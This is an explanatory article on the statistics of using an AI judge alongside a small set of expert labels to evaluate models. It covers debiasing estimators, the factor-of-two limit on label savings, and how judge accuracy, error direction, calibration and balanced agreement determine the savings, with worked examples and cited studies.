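# When a more accurate AI judge can save more than half of the human labels in model evaluation

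## How a few trusted labels correct an AI judge, and why the saving stops at two

To evaluate an AI model, researchers usually give it a set of prompts, score each output and report the average. Scoring a multiple-choice exam is easy with an answer key, but someone with the right expertise has to read a medical answer, a long piece of code or a reply to a dangerous request, which is slow and expensive. Many evaluators therefore use a second AI model to do the scoring, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The judge can score millions of responses in minutes, but it makes mistakes that do not cancel out over a large sample.

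One remedy, called debiasing, is to keep the judge, pay experts to label a small share of the outputs, measure on that share how far the judge is off, and correct the overall average accordingly. The corrected average is right in expectation. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, debiasing can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. This limit does not apply to judges that are sufficiently more accurate than the model.

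### The setting

Every output is either good or bad. Depending on the evaluation, "good" may mean a correct answer, a response that a human rater preferred to a rival model's, or a safe reply to a harmful prompt. A trusted label is the costly good-or-bad score that the evaluation treats as true. The evaluator wants to know the model score b, the share of outputs that are truly good.

The judge gives each output a cheap verdict, pass or fail. Its true acceptance rate p is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its true rejection rate q is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Together with b, these two rates determine the joint distribution of verdicts and labels. The same mathematics applies to judges that aren't language models, such as crowdworkers standing in for experts.

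The evaluator has n outputs with both a trusted label and a verdict, and a much larger number N with a verdict only.

### Why raw verdicts mislead

Suppose a model has b = 0.9 and the judge has p = q = 0.9. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are good, and the judge wrongly fails 90 of them. The other 100 are bad, and it wrongly passes 10. In total it passes 820, so the model appears to score 82% when its real score is 90%. A larger sample does not help, since a million verdicts give a very precise 82%. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model score is the judge bias:

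judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term comes from false acceptances and the second from false rejections. Here the bias is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. The judge underrates good models more than bad ones because good models have more good outputs for it to reject by mistake.

If the judge's bias were the same for every model, the ranking would still be correct, but the bias can differ between models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. Model A agrees with the judge on those 80 and on the 15 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 95 even though only 85 of its answers are correct. Model B has 95 correct answers but agrees with the judge on only 85 questions, so it ranks below Model A. Dorner and colleagues proved that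 this reversal always happens when the questions have two possible answers and the evaluated models are right wherever the judge is right. In a less contrived test, they used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, to grade the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The judge did not completely reverse the ranking, but it scrambled it badly.

A judge with high agreement, the share of outputs on which its verdict matches the human label, can still rank models incorrectly. At 95% agreement, its bias can be anywhere from −5 to +5 percentage points for a reasonably good model. Two models therefore have to differ by more than 10 points before raw verdicts are sure to rank them correctly, but leading models often differ by only one or two.

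Confidence intervals built on raw verdicts fail too. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. They computed intervals that should have contained the true win rate 90% of the time. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals built on raw verdicts contained it in none of 1,000 random splits of the data. For GPT-5.2 on one pair, the intervals nearly always contained it, but only because the judge's errors canceled out.

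### Adding back the measured gap

The standard correction comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It takes two steps. First, average the judge's verdicts over the N outputs without labels. Second, on the n labelled outputs, subtract the judge's pass rate from the share that the experts accepted, and add the difference to the average from the first step:

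estimate = J_N + (L − J_n)

J_N is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs, J_n is its pass rate on the labelled ones, and L is the share of labelled outputs that the experts accepted. The bracket estimates the negative of the judge's bias. The two pass rates cancel in expectation, leaving L, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is.

Say the judge passes 82% of 20,000 unlabelled outputs. Experts label another 200 and accept 183 of them, or 91.5%, while the judge passes 166 of the same 200, or 83%. The estimate is 0.82 + (0.915 − 0.83) = 0.905.

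This plain version is unbiased, but it can be less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge. Its noise comes from the bracket, and with unlimited verdicts its variance is Var(s − v)/n, where s is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the running example, s − v equals +1 for 9% of outputs, −1 for 1% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.0936 per output. The labels alone have a variance of b(1 − b) = 0.09 per output, so running the judge over 20,000 outputs has made the estimate slightly less precise.

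This result holds beyond the chosen numbers. The judge's error rate, d, is one minus the agreement. The variance of s − v is d minus the square of the judge bias, and the bias is at most d in size, so the variance is at least d(1 − d). If the judge is no more accurate than the model and errs no more than half the time, then d(1 − d) is at least b(1 − b), the variance of the labels, so the plain correction never beats the labels alone.

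### Giving the judge less weight

The fix is to let the verdicts move the estimate by less than their full amount. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a weight λ for this purpose:

estimate = L + λ(J_N − J_n)

With λ = 1 the formula gives the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it gives the average of the labels. The evaluator starts from the experts' average and adjusts it if the judge's verdicts suggest that the labelled sample was easier or harder than the whole. In the example, the judge passed 83% of the labelled outputs and 82% of the others, which suggests that the labelled ones were slightly easier, so the estimate should come down a little from 91.5%.

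How far to scale down the correction depends on how well the judge's verdict predicts whether an output is good. Of the 820 outputs in 1,000 that the judge passes, 810 (98.8%) are good. Of the 180 it fails, 90 (50%) are good. An output the judge passes is therefore about 49 percentage points more likely to be good than one it fails, and when verdicts are plentiful, that difference is the best value of λ. One extra point in the judge's pass rate is evidence of about half an extra point in the true score. The plain correction counts it as a full point, which is why it adds noise. With λ = 0.49, the estimate becomes 0.915 − 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.910.

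On the Chatbot Arena votes, Chen, Lu and colleagues found that the 90% intervals of the weighted version were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, against 35 to 44 for the plain one. The judges were weak, with p + q between 1.14 and 1.46, on a scale where a judge that guesses scores 1 and a perfect one scores 2. With judges this weak, most of the improvement must come from giving their verdicts less weight.

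In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that with very few labels, the weighted estimate can be worse than one from the labels alone. The theory below assumes the best λ is known.

### The label-savings factor

The label-savings factor τ is the variance of the labels-only estimate divided by the variance of the debiased one. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so τ = 1.5 means that 100 labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 150 without it.

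Working out τ takes a few lines. When verdicts are unlimited, J_N has no noise, and what is left is the noise in L − λJ_n, the average of s − λv over n outputs. For a single output,

Var(s − λv) = Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, v) + λ² Var(v)

This is a parabola in λ with its lowest point at λ = Cov(s, v)/Var(v). Putting that value back in leaves Var(s) − Cov(s, v)²/Var(v), which is the same as Var(s)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. The labels alone have variance Var(s), so

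τ = 1/(1 − ρ²)

For pass-or-fail verdicts, with m = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) for the judge's overall pass rate, the correlation is

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (m(1 − m))

In the running example, m = 0.82 and ρ² = 0.09 × 0.64 / 0.1476, or about 0.39. That gives τ ≈ 1.64, so 200 trusted labels combined with the judge are as precise as about 328 trusted labels alone. The 95% margin of error shrinks from about 4.2 percentage points to about 3.2.

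When N is finite the variance splits neatly in two:

variance = Var(s) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)]

A share ρ² of the uncertainty shrinks with the total number of outputs, which is easy to increase. The remaining share, 1 − ρ², shrinks only with the number of trusted labels. With 200 labels and 2,000 further verdicts, τ in the example is about 1.55. Ten times as many verdicts raise it to about 1.63, and adding more beyond that raises it almost no further.

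Statisticians knew this formula long before anyone used language models as judges. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating change in a proportion by combining measurements*, took it from Tenenbein's 1970 work and applied it to Norwegian employment figures, with administrative registers as the cheap, fallible classifier and a labour force survey as the accurate one. The squared correlation was called the "reliability coefficient". Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the same idea to text generation and calculated that halving the labelling cost takes a correlation of at least 0.707, even when the human judgments contain no noise. The automatic metrics of the time, which mostly counted overlapping words, fell far short of that and saved 7–13%.

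The label-savings factor rises steeply when ρ² is high. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rough planning rule that the judge removes a share ρ² of the labels needed. That is half of them at ρ² = 0.5, a label-savings factor of 2, and 90% at ρ² = 0.9, a factor of 10.

### No unbiased estimator does better

Theorem 5 of Dorner and colleagues shows that, in their setting, no unbiased estimator of b has a lower variance than the weighted estimator with the best λ. The available data are n outputs with both labels and verdicts and N with verdicts only, all independent random draws.

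The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. The limit depends on how strongly the probability of the observed data changes with the unknown parameters. There are only three parameters here, b, p and q, because a label and a verdict can combine in only four ways. Dorner and colleagues wrote down the information that each kind of observation carries about the three parameters, added it up over n + N outputs and inverted the resulting matrix with computer algebra. The entry for b equals the variance of the weighted estimator.

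Two other derivations reach the same result. Chaganty and colleagues had already shown that no unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance than the weighted one. Chen, Lu and colleagues used the theory of efficient estimation in large samples and found that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, the weighted estimator reaches the lowest possible variance, while the plain one does so only if the judge is perfect. The older method of estimating p and q first and then solving for b does worse still. Its intervals on the Chatbot Arena votes were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information.

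The theorem covers methods that sample outputs uniformly and treat labels and verdicts as black boxes. It assumes that draws are independent and identically distributed, so it does not cover methods that choose which outputs to label. The version that Dorner and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 left this assumption implicit, but the January 2026 revision states it.

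### Why the correlation stays low

With the best known estimator, the label saving depends on ρ². Theorem 6 of Dorner and colleagues shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the agreement lies between one half and the model score b. By the formula for τ, the label-savings factor is then at most 2, however many verdicts the evaluator collects. This factor-of-two limit requires agreement of at least one half because a judge that is wrong most of the time can be very informative if the evaluator reverses its verdicts.

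The condition is meant to describe a new model that outperforms its judge. Agreement and model score measure different things, but for questions with two possible answers, the judge's agreement with the experts is its own accuracy. Comparing it with b therefore shows whether the judge or the model is better at the task. Where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, a judge may agree with the experts far more often than the model succeeds, and the theorem does not apply.

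The bound holds because a judge whose agreement is no higher than b makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. With b = 0.9, the model fails on 100 of 1,000 outputs, and the judge's only task is to find those failures. A judge with agreement of at most 0.9 makes at least 100 mistakes of its own on the same 1,000 outputs.

The effect of those 100 mistakes depends on where they fall. The best case for the evaluator is a judge that never passes a bad output, so all its mistakes are false rejections. It then fails 200 outputs, the 100 bad ones and 100 good ones. Every output it passes is good, so only the failed outputs remain uncertain. Each of those is equally likely to be good or bad, which gives a variance of ¼. They make up a share 2(1 − b) of all outputs, so the variance that only trusted labels can remove is (1 − b)/2. Without the judge, the variance would be b(1 − b).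 Dividing b(1 − b) by (1 − b)/2 gives τ = 2b.

At b = 0.9 that is 1.8, and at b = 0.99 it is 1.98. The formula approaches its limit of two as the model nears perfect accuracy, provided the judge is equally accurate and makes no false acceptances. Dorner and colleagues confirm in an appendix that 2b is the ceiling for a judge that errs at least as often as the model, whatever its mix of false acceptances and false rejections.

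Distributing the same 100 mistakes differently gives worse results. The table compares four judges that each agree with the experts on 90% of outputs, assuming a model with b = 0.9 and unlimited verdicts from each judge.

| How the judge's mistakes fall, per 1,000 outputs | Raw pass rate | ρ² | τ | 200 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false rejections, no false acceptances | 80% | 0.44 | 1.80 | 360 |
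| 90 false rejections, 10 false acceptances (p = q = 0.9) | 82% | 0.39 | 1.64 | 328 |
| 50 false rejections, 50 false acceptances | 90% | 0.20 | 1.25 | 249 |
| No false rejections, 100 false acceptances | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 200 |

The judge in the last row passes everything, so its verdicts contain no information. It has 90% agreement only because 90% of the outputs are good. The third row is perhaps more surprising, because that judge's raw pass rate is exactly right, yet it saves far fewer labels than the judge in the first row, whose pass rate is ten points too low. The evaluator can easily correct a steady bias once there are labels to measure it with, and a judge with no bias has no advantage here because the evaluator doesn't know in advance that the bias is zero. The evaluator needs verdicts that separate good outputs from bad ones, and a judge that misses half of the failures does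 this poorly.

A given rate of agreement also tends to mean a higher correlation when good and bad outputs are about equally common. In one of Swensen's constructed examples, the cheap classifier agrees with the accurate one on only 86% of cases, but 55% of the population is in the category of interest. The squared correlation is 0.51, higher than for any judge in the table. Mistakes on 14% of cases do limited damage here because the smaller group makes up 45% of the population. If that group made up only 10%, mistakes on 10% of cases would be as numerous as the group itself and would weaken the correlation much more.

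A judge can come close to the last row without passing everything, if it gets the same questions wrong as the model it evaluates. Models tend to be similar, and a better one often succeeds on nearly everything a weaker one does. In the earlier test with 100 yes-or-no questions, both models were right wherever the judge was right, so whenever one of them failed, the judge had made the same mistake and passed the answer. That made q equal to 0. Dorner and colleagues proved that τ cannot exceed 1.125 in such a case. For models A and B it is about 1.01, so 200 trusted labels with the judge's help give an estimate about as precise as 202 without it.

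## How much more accurate the judge must be

An appendix to the paper by Dorner and colleagues extends the factor-of-two limit to judges that are better than the model they evaluate. The new limit depends on the error ratio ε, the judge's error rate divided by the model's:

ε = d / (1 − b)

If the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, with ε no larger than 1, then τ is at most 2/ε. A judge that errs half as often as the model can therefore at most quadruple the trusted labels, and one that errs a tenth as often can multiply them by at most 20. For pass-or-fail verdicts (Theorem 16), the proof assumes that the model is right at least half the time and that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time. Theorem 15 gives a matching bound for graded verdicts, where the judge gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

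A pass-or-fail judge cannot reach the bound. For example, if a model has b = 0.9 and the judge errs on 5% of outputs, the error ratio is 0.5, so the bound allows a label-savings factor of 4. The best possible pass-or-fail judge with that error rate reaches 2.7.

### The exact ceiling for pass-or-fail verdicts

The paper does not give the exact ceiling for pass-or-fail judges. We derive it here by holding b and d fixed and finding the split of a judge's errors between false acceptances and false rejections that saves the most labels.

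The split determines the judge's pass rate m, because each false acceptance raises m and each false rejection lowers it. A judge with only false rejections has m = b − d, and one with only false acceptances has m = b + d. The covariance follows from a counting argument. The sum b + m counts each output that is both good and passed twice, and each disagreement once. The share of outputs that are both good and passed is therefore (b + m − d)/2, so

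Cov(s, v) = (b + m − d)/2 − bm

ρ² = Cov(s, v)² / (b(1 − b) m(1 − m))

The covariance is a linear function of m. Since 1/(m(1 − m)) equals 1/m + 1/(1 − m), ρ² is the sum of two terms, each the square of a linear function divided by a positive linear function. Such terms are convex, meaning their graphs never curve downward, and so is their sum. A convex function on an interval has its maximum at an endpoint, so for a given error rate, the most useful judge makes only one kind of error.

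Suppose it makes only false rejections. As in the previous section, only the outputs it fails remain uncertain. They are a share 1 − b + d of the total and consist of d good ones and 1 − b bad ones. The variance left over after the verdict is d(1 − b)/(1 − b + d). Dividing b(1 − b) by this gives

τ = b + b(1 − b)/d

The same steps for a judge with only false acceptances give

τ = (1 − b) + b(1 − b)/d

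The ceiling is the larger of the two. When d is no larger than b or 1 − b,

highest possible τ = max(b, 1 − b) + b(1 − b)/d

For a model that is right at least half the time, this ceiling equals b(1 + 1/ε). Dorner and colleagues derive 2b/ε in their proof before rounding b up to 1. At ε = 1, both expressions equal the 2b of the previous section, but as the judge improves, the exact ceiling approaches half of 2b/ε.

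### What each level of saving requires

Solving the ceiling for d gives the highest error rate that still allows a given saving. When b is at least one half, this rate is d = b(1 − b)/(τ − b).

| Model score b | Doubling the labels (τ = 2) | τ = 3 | τ = 5 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
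| 0.95 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

These error rates are for the best case, in which all of the judge's errors are false rejections. For a model with b = 0.9, the judge must agree with the experts on at least 91.8% of outputs to double the effective number of labels, and on 99% to multiply it by ten. For a model with b = 0.95, the judge can make at most about one error in 190 outputs to achieve the tenfold increase.

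How much more accurate the judge must be also depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is right half the time, the judge must make a third as many errors as the model to halve the number of human labels needed. If the model is right 95% of the time (b = 0.95), the judge can achieve the same saving with an error rate of 4.5%, against the model's 5%. Large savings require a much more accurate judge, however accurate the model is. For a nearly perfect model, a tenfold saving requires the judge to make a ninth as many errors as the model. The formula 2/ε would give a fifth.

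The table assumes unlimited verdicts, and this assumption matters more for large savings than for small ones. With 200 trusted labels and 2,000 further verdicts, even a perfect judge cannot exceed a factor of 11, since there are only 2,200 outputs in total. A judge that would reach a factor of 10 with unlimited verdicts reaches 5.5 with this many.

A pass-or-fail judge needs agreement above 82.8% to beat a factor of two, whatever model it evaluates. The highest error rate that still allows doubling is b(1 − b)/(2 − b), which is largest at b = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, where it equals 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. The same threshold applies to models that are mostly wrong, because exchanging "good" and "bad" leaves the problem unchanged. The only exception is a judge that is wrong more than 82.8% of the time, whose verdicts the evaluator can reverse.

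For a model that is mostly right, the ceiling can exceed two only if the judge is more accurate than the model, but even a more accurate judge may not be enough. If the model is right half the time and the judge agrees with the experts on 80% of outputs, the judge is 30 percentage points more accurate, yet the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.25/0.2 = 1.75. If the model is right 90% of the time (b = 0.9) and the judge agrees with the experts on 91% of outputs, the ceiling is 1.9.

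### Why the direction of the errors matters

At b = 0.9 and d = 0.05, the judge makes 50 errors per 1,000 outputs. If all 50 are false rejections, τ is 2.7. If all 50 are false acceptances, τ is 1.9, so the judge cannot double the effective number of labels even though it makes half as many errors as the model. An even split of 25 and 25 gives about 2.1. A judge with p = q = 0.95 gives about 2.5, with 45 false rejections and only 5 false acceptances, because there are nine times as many good outputs as bad ones.

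The reason is that the two judges' errors are mixed with different numbers of correctly judged outputs. The judge with only false rejections fails 150 outputs, of which 50 are good and 100 are bad, and all the outputs it passes are good. The judge with only false acceptances passes 950 outputs, of which 50 are bad and 900 are good. The remaining variance is proportional to 50 × 100/150, or about 33, in the first case and to 50 × 900/950, or about 47, in the second.

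The gap between the two ceilings is 2b − 1, whatever the judge's error rate. At b = 0.9 the gap is 0.8. That is enough to determine whether a judge with a 5% error rate can push τ above 2, but it matters little when τ is near 10. When the model is usually wrong, as on a very hard benchmark, the preference reverses, and false acceptances do less damage than false rejections.

When the judge's errors fall in the favorable direction, an evaluator benefits only by weighting the judge's verdicts. With the plain, unweighted correction, the factor in this example is about 1.9 whether the errors are all false rejections or all false acceptances.

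Language models used as judges tend to make the less useful kind of error, which is accepting bad output. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback of all 14. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

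A judge with exactly p = 0.96 and q = 0.25 would agree with the experts on about 91% of this feedback. Its label-savings factor would be 1.06, so 200 trusted labels used with the judge would be as informative as about 212 without it. Combining judges did not solve the problem. A majority vote of the 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The best voting rule that Jain and colleagues found rejected an item if at least four judges voted against it. This rule rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, which would give a factor of about 1.09 by the same formula.

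Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key tend to err the other way, by rejecting correct answers. In their review *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these programs accept are correct, but that the programs accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers. Most of the mistaken rejections come from differences in notation or format. On general-science questions, the programs accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers.

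The paper *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares the two kinds of judge on 500 mathematics problems answered by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rule-based checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances. In one case, it rejected a decimal equal to the correct fraction. The language model judge made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances.

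These counts allow a rough estimate of the savings. At least 168 of the answers must have been wrong, so the evaluated model scored at most 66%. If it scored at least 50%, the ceiling formula gives between 2.8 and 2.9 for the rule-based checker, because all its errors were false rejections. The ceiling for the language model's verdicts would be at most 1.1. With a stronger model, however, the checker's 10.4% error rate would be too high to save more than half of the labels, since the ceiling at b = 0.9 is below 1.8.

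Whether a judge accepts or rejects too many answers depends on what it checks. Unit tests for code accept too many programs, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input. Gupta and Joshi report that scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell by as much as 19 to 29% when programs had to pass 80 times as many tests. Some model-based judges are strict. In one test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of the incorrect answers but rejected 39% of the correct ones. At those rates, a model with b = 0.9 would have a τ of only about 1.14 because of the many false rejections.

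### Judges that express confidence

A pass-or-fail verdict discards information about how sure the judge is. A graded verdict t, between 0 and 1, keeps it. To compare graded judges with models, Dorner and colleagues define the soft agreement:

soft agreement = E[st + (1 − s)(1 − t)]

A verdict of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the output is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Soft agreement is the average of these scores over all outputs. If every verdict is exactly 0 or 1, it equals ordinary agreement.

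This definition makes sense only if a verdict of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the output is good. Many judges are overconfident or use only part of the scale. Recalibration replaces each verdict t with the fraction of outputs receiving it that are actually good, r = P(s = 1 | t). If half of the outputs that receive a 0.8 are good, the recalibrated verdict is 0.5.

For a recalibrated verdict, the label-savings factor has a simple form. Among the outputs with a given r, a share r is good, so the average label is r and the variance of the labels is r(1 − r). The total variance of the labels therefore has two parts, the variation in r and the average variance that remains at each value of r:

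b(1 − b) = Var(r) + E[r(1 − r)]

Because the average label at each value of r is r itself, the covariance of s and r equals Var(r). The best weight λ = Cov(s, r)/Var(r) is therefore 1, and the verdict removes exactly Var(r) from the variance. What remains is E[r(1 − r)], so with unlimited verdicts

τ = b(1 − b) / E[r(1 − r)]

An output with r = 0 or r = 1 adds nothing to the denominator, and one with r = 0.5 adds the most. A judge saves many labels if it is certain and correct about most outputs.

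The soft agreement leads to the bound. An output with recalibrated verdict r contributes r² + (1 − r)², or 1 − 2r(1 − r), to the soft agreement on average. The soft error rate, one minus the soft agreement, is therefore 2E[r(1 − r)]. Substituting this gives

τ = 2b(1 − b) / (soft error rate) = 2b/ε

Here ε is the soft error rate divided by the model's error rate. Since b is at most 1, τ is at most 2/ε (Theorem 15). If the recalibrated judge's soft agreement is no higher than the model score, ε is at least 1, so τ is at most 2, which is the factor-of-two limit (Theorem 10).

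Before rounding, this is an equality, so b and the soft agreement of a recalibrated judge together determine the savings exactly. Ordinary agreement only sets a ceiling on the savings of a pass-or-fail judge. The bound also holds for graded verdicts that haven't been recalibrated, because the recalibrated verdict predicts the label with the smallest squared error of any function of t, and so its correlation with the label is at least as high as the raw verdict's.

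The same formula explains why pass-or-fail judges fall short of 2b/ε when ε is their ordinary error ratio. At b = 0.9, the best judge with 5% errors fails 150 of every 1,000 outputs, and 50 of those 150 are good. After recalibration, its verdict is 1 for every output it passes and 1/3 for every output it fails. The soft error rate is 0.15 × 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 6.7%, which is higher than the ordinary error rate of 5%. All 150 failed outputs get the same verdict, so the evaluator cannot separate the clear failures from the doubtful cases.

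### One judge, four ways to use it

Suppose a judge sorts 1,000 outputs of a model with b = 0.9 into three groups. It gives a confidence of 0.9 to 850 outputs, all of them good. It gives 0.8 to 100 outputs, half of them good, and 0.1 to the last 50, all of them bad. The judge ranks the groups correctly, but its confidence in the middle group is far too high.

| How the evaluator uses the judge's confidence | τ | 200 labels do the work of |
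|---|---|---|
| Pass every output with at least 0.5 | 1.90 | 380 |
| Pass every output with at least 0.85 | 2.70 | 540 |
| Use the raw confidence with the best weight | 2.40 | 479 |
| Recalibrate to 1, 0.5 and 0 | 3.60 | 720 |

The first two rows have the same 5% error rate, but the errors are all false acceptances with the lower cutoff and all false rejections with the higher one. The raw confidence does worse than the better cutoff because 0.8 is so close to 0.9 that the doubtful outputs look almost as safe as the good ones. Recalibration moves the doubtful outputs to 0.5 and raises the soft agreement from 86% to 95% without changing the judge.

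No judge with this error rate can do better than the last row. Suppose the evaluator converts recalibrated verdicts to a pass when r is above one half and a fail otherwise. The chance of an error on an output is then the smaller of r and 1 − r. The product r(1 − r) is at least half of that chance, with equality only when r is 0, 0.5 or 1. So τ is at most 2b(1 − b)/d, where d is the error rate of the pass-or-fail verdicts. A judge reaches this limit if it is certain and right about most outputs and gives even odds on the rest.

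Graded verdicts therefore relax the requirements in the earlier table. At b = 0.9, the highest error rate that allows a twofold saving rises only from 8.2% to 9%, but for a tenfold saving it rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. The minimum agreement needed to exceed a twofold saving on any model falls from 82.8% to 75%. These figures assume an ideal judge whose verdicts identify exactly which outputs it cannot assess. Real confidence scores are less informative, but they still saved more labels than pass-or-fail verdicts in tests by Dorner and colleagues.

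### Calibrating with the same trusted labels

In practice, the evaluator has to learn the recalibration from the trusted labels. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) shows how much a poor calibration increases the variance. With unlimited verdicts, the variance per label is the sum of an unavoidable part, which no use of the verdicts could remove, and the variance of the gap between the evaluator's score and the ideal score. A constant gap does no harm, because the trusted labels correct it. In the example with three groups, the unavoidable part is 0.025, and using the raw confidence with its best weight adds about 0.0125.

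They compare two ways of calibrating. Linear calibration fits a straight line from the judge's scores to the labels. In large samples it is equivalent to choosing the best weight λ, so in the example it would give 2.4. Isotonic calibration can fit any function that never decreases. It sorts the labelled outputs by the judge's score and averages the labels of neighboring outputs wherever a higher score comes with a lower share of good outputs. In the example, with enough labels, it would recover the values 1, 0.5 and 0 and give 3.6. For pass-or-fail verdicts the two methods give the same result, since a straight line can pass through any two points.

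van der Laan and van der Laan prove that, in large samples, isotonic calibration gives the lowest variance of any nondecreasing transformation of the score. Their analysis also extends the optimality result of the previous section, which covered only pass-or-fail verdicts. In large samples, an estimator that uses the ideal recalibrated score reaches the lowest variance available to any well-behaved method that sees only the verdicts and the labels.

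With few labels, the more flexible method has little data for some groups. A sample of 200 labels from the example would contain about 20 outputs from the doubtful group and 10 from the bad one. An estimate of the share of good outputs in the doubtful group would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. van der Laan and van der Laan therefore suggest that linear calibration can be more stable when labels are scarce. Using the same labels to fit the calibration and to estimate the score also introduces a small bias, which disappears in large samples. They describe versions that remove this bias entirely by fitting the calibration for each output without using that output.

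### Balanced agreement as a better guide

Raw agreement is a poor way to choose a judge because it mostly measures accuracy on the more common kind of output. It equals bp + (1 − b)q, so at b = 0.9, the rate at which the judge catches bad outputs, q, has a weight of only one tenth. That is why the judge in the previous section that passed everything had 90% agreement but saved no labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can be useless at any level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, even if it has no bias.

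As an alternative they propose the balanced agreement, (p + q)/2, which gives both rates equal weight. A judge that guesses scores 50% however good the model is. Theorem 12 shows that balanced agreement limits ρ² from both sides. With J = p + q − 1, which is twice the balanced agreement minus 1,

4b(1 − b)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ |J|

The lower limit follows from the previous section's formula, ρ² = b(1 − b)J²/(m(1 − m)), because m(1 − m) is at most one quarter. The upper limit follows from writing ρ² as the product of J and the weight λ. Here J is the chance that the judge passes a good output minus the chance that it passes a bad one, and λ is the chance that a passed output is good minus the chance that a failed one is good. Since λ cannot exceed 1 in size, ρ² cannot exceed the size of J.

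The upper limit allows a quick test. A factor above two requires ρ² above 0.5, so balanced agreement must exceed 75%. Both p and q must also exceed 50%, because J cannot exceed the smaller of the two. A factor above 10 requires balanced agreement above 95% and both rates above 90%. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested clearly fail this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected the most invalid feedback, had q = 0.535 and p = 0.838, so its balanced agreement was about 69%.

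Gemini's results also show that a judge with lower raw agreement can save more labels. When 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, Gemini's rates imply raw agreement of about 82%, compared with 91% for the judge with p = 0.96 and q = 0.25. But Gemini's label-savings factor is slightly higher, at 1.07 compared with 1.06. Balanced agreement ranks the two judges in the same order as the label-savings factor, at 69% for Gemini and about 61% for the other judge.

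Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the same measure for a different purpose, comparing models by raw verdicts without debiasing. If a judge's p and q are the same for two models, the difference it measures between them is J times the true difference, so a judge with J = 0.8 shrinks a gap of 5 points to 4. In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models. The judge with the highest ordinary accuracy was the best in 67.5%.

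Balanced accuracy is a less reliable guide to how many labels a judge saves. In one example from Collot and colleagues, 20% of 1,000 responses show the target behavior. Judge A detects 50 of the 200 cases and raises 20 false alarms, while judge B detects only 40 but raises none. A has the higher balanced accuracy, about 61% against 60%. But the squared correlation is 0.12 for A and 0.17 for B, so B has the higher label-savings factor, 1.20 against 1.14. An evaluator who debiases gains more from B's lack of false alarms than from A's ten extra detections. Collot and colleagues note that debiasing depends on the correlation.

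The limits in Theorem 12 allow such reversals, especially when failures are rare. At b = 0.9, two judges with the same balanced agreement of 95% can produce very different savings. A judge with p = 0.9 and q = 1 makes 90 false rejections per 1,000 outputs and has τ = 1.9, while a judge with p = 1 and q = 0.9 makes 10 false acceptances and has τ = 9.1. The earlier finding that false rejections do less damage still holds when the total number of errors is fixed, but here the first judge makes nine times as many errors as the second.

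An evaluator who already has trusted labels can skip these proxies and estimate ρ² directly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates debiased statistical tests and recommends a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4. At 0.6, the tests behaved as if there were about 2.3 times as many labels. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to be useful, with an average factor of 1.06 in the weakest case. A judge at the recommended minimum of 0.4 would multiply the effective number of labels by 1.67 with unlimited verdicts, which is less than double.

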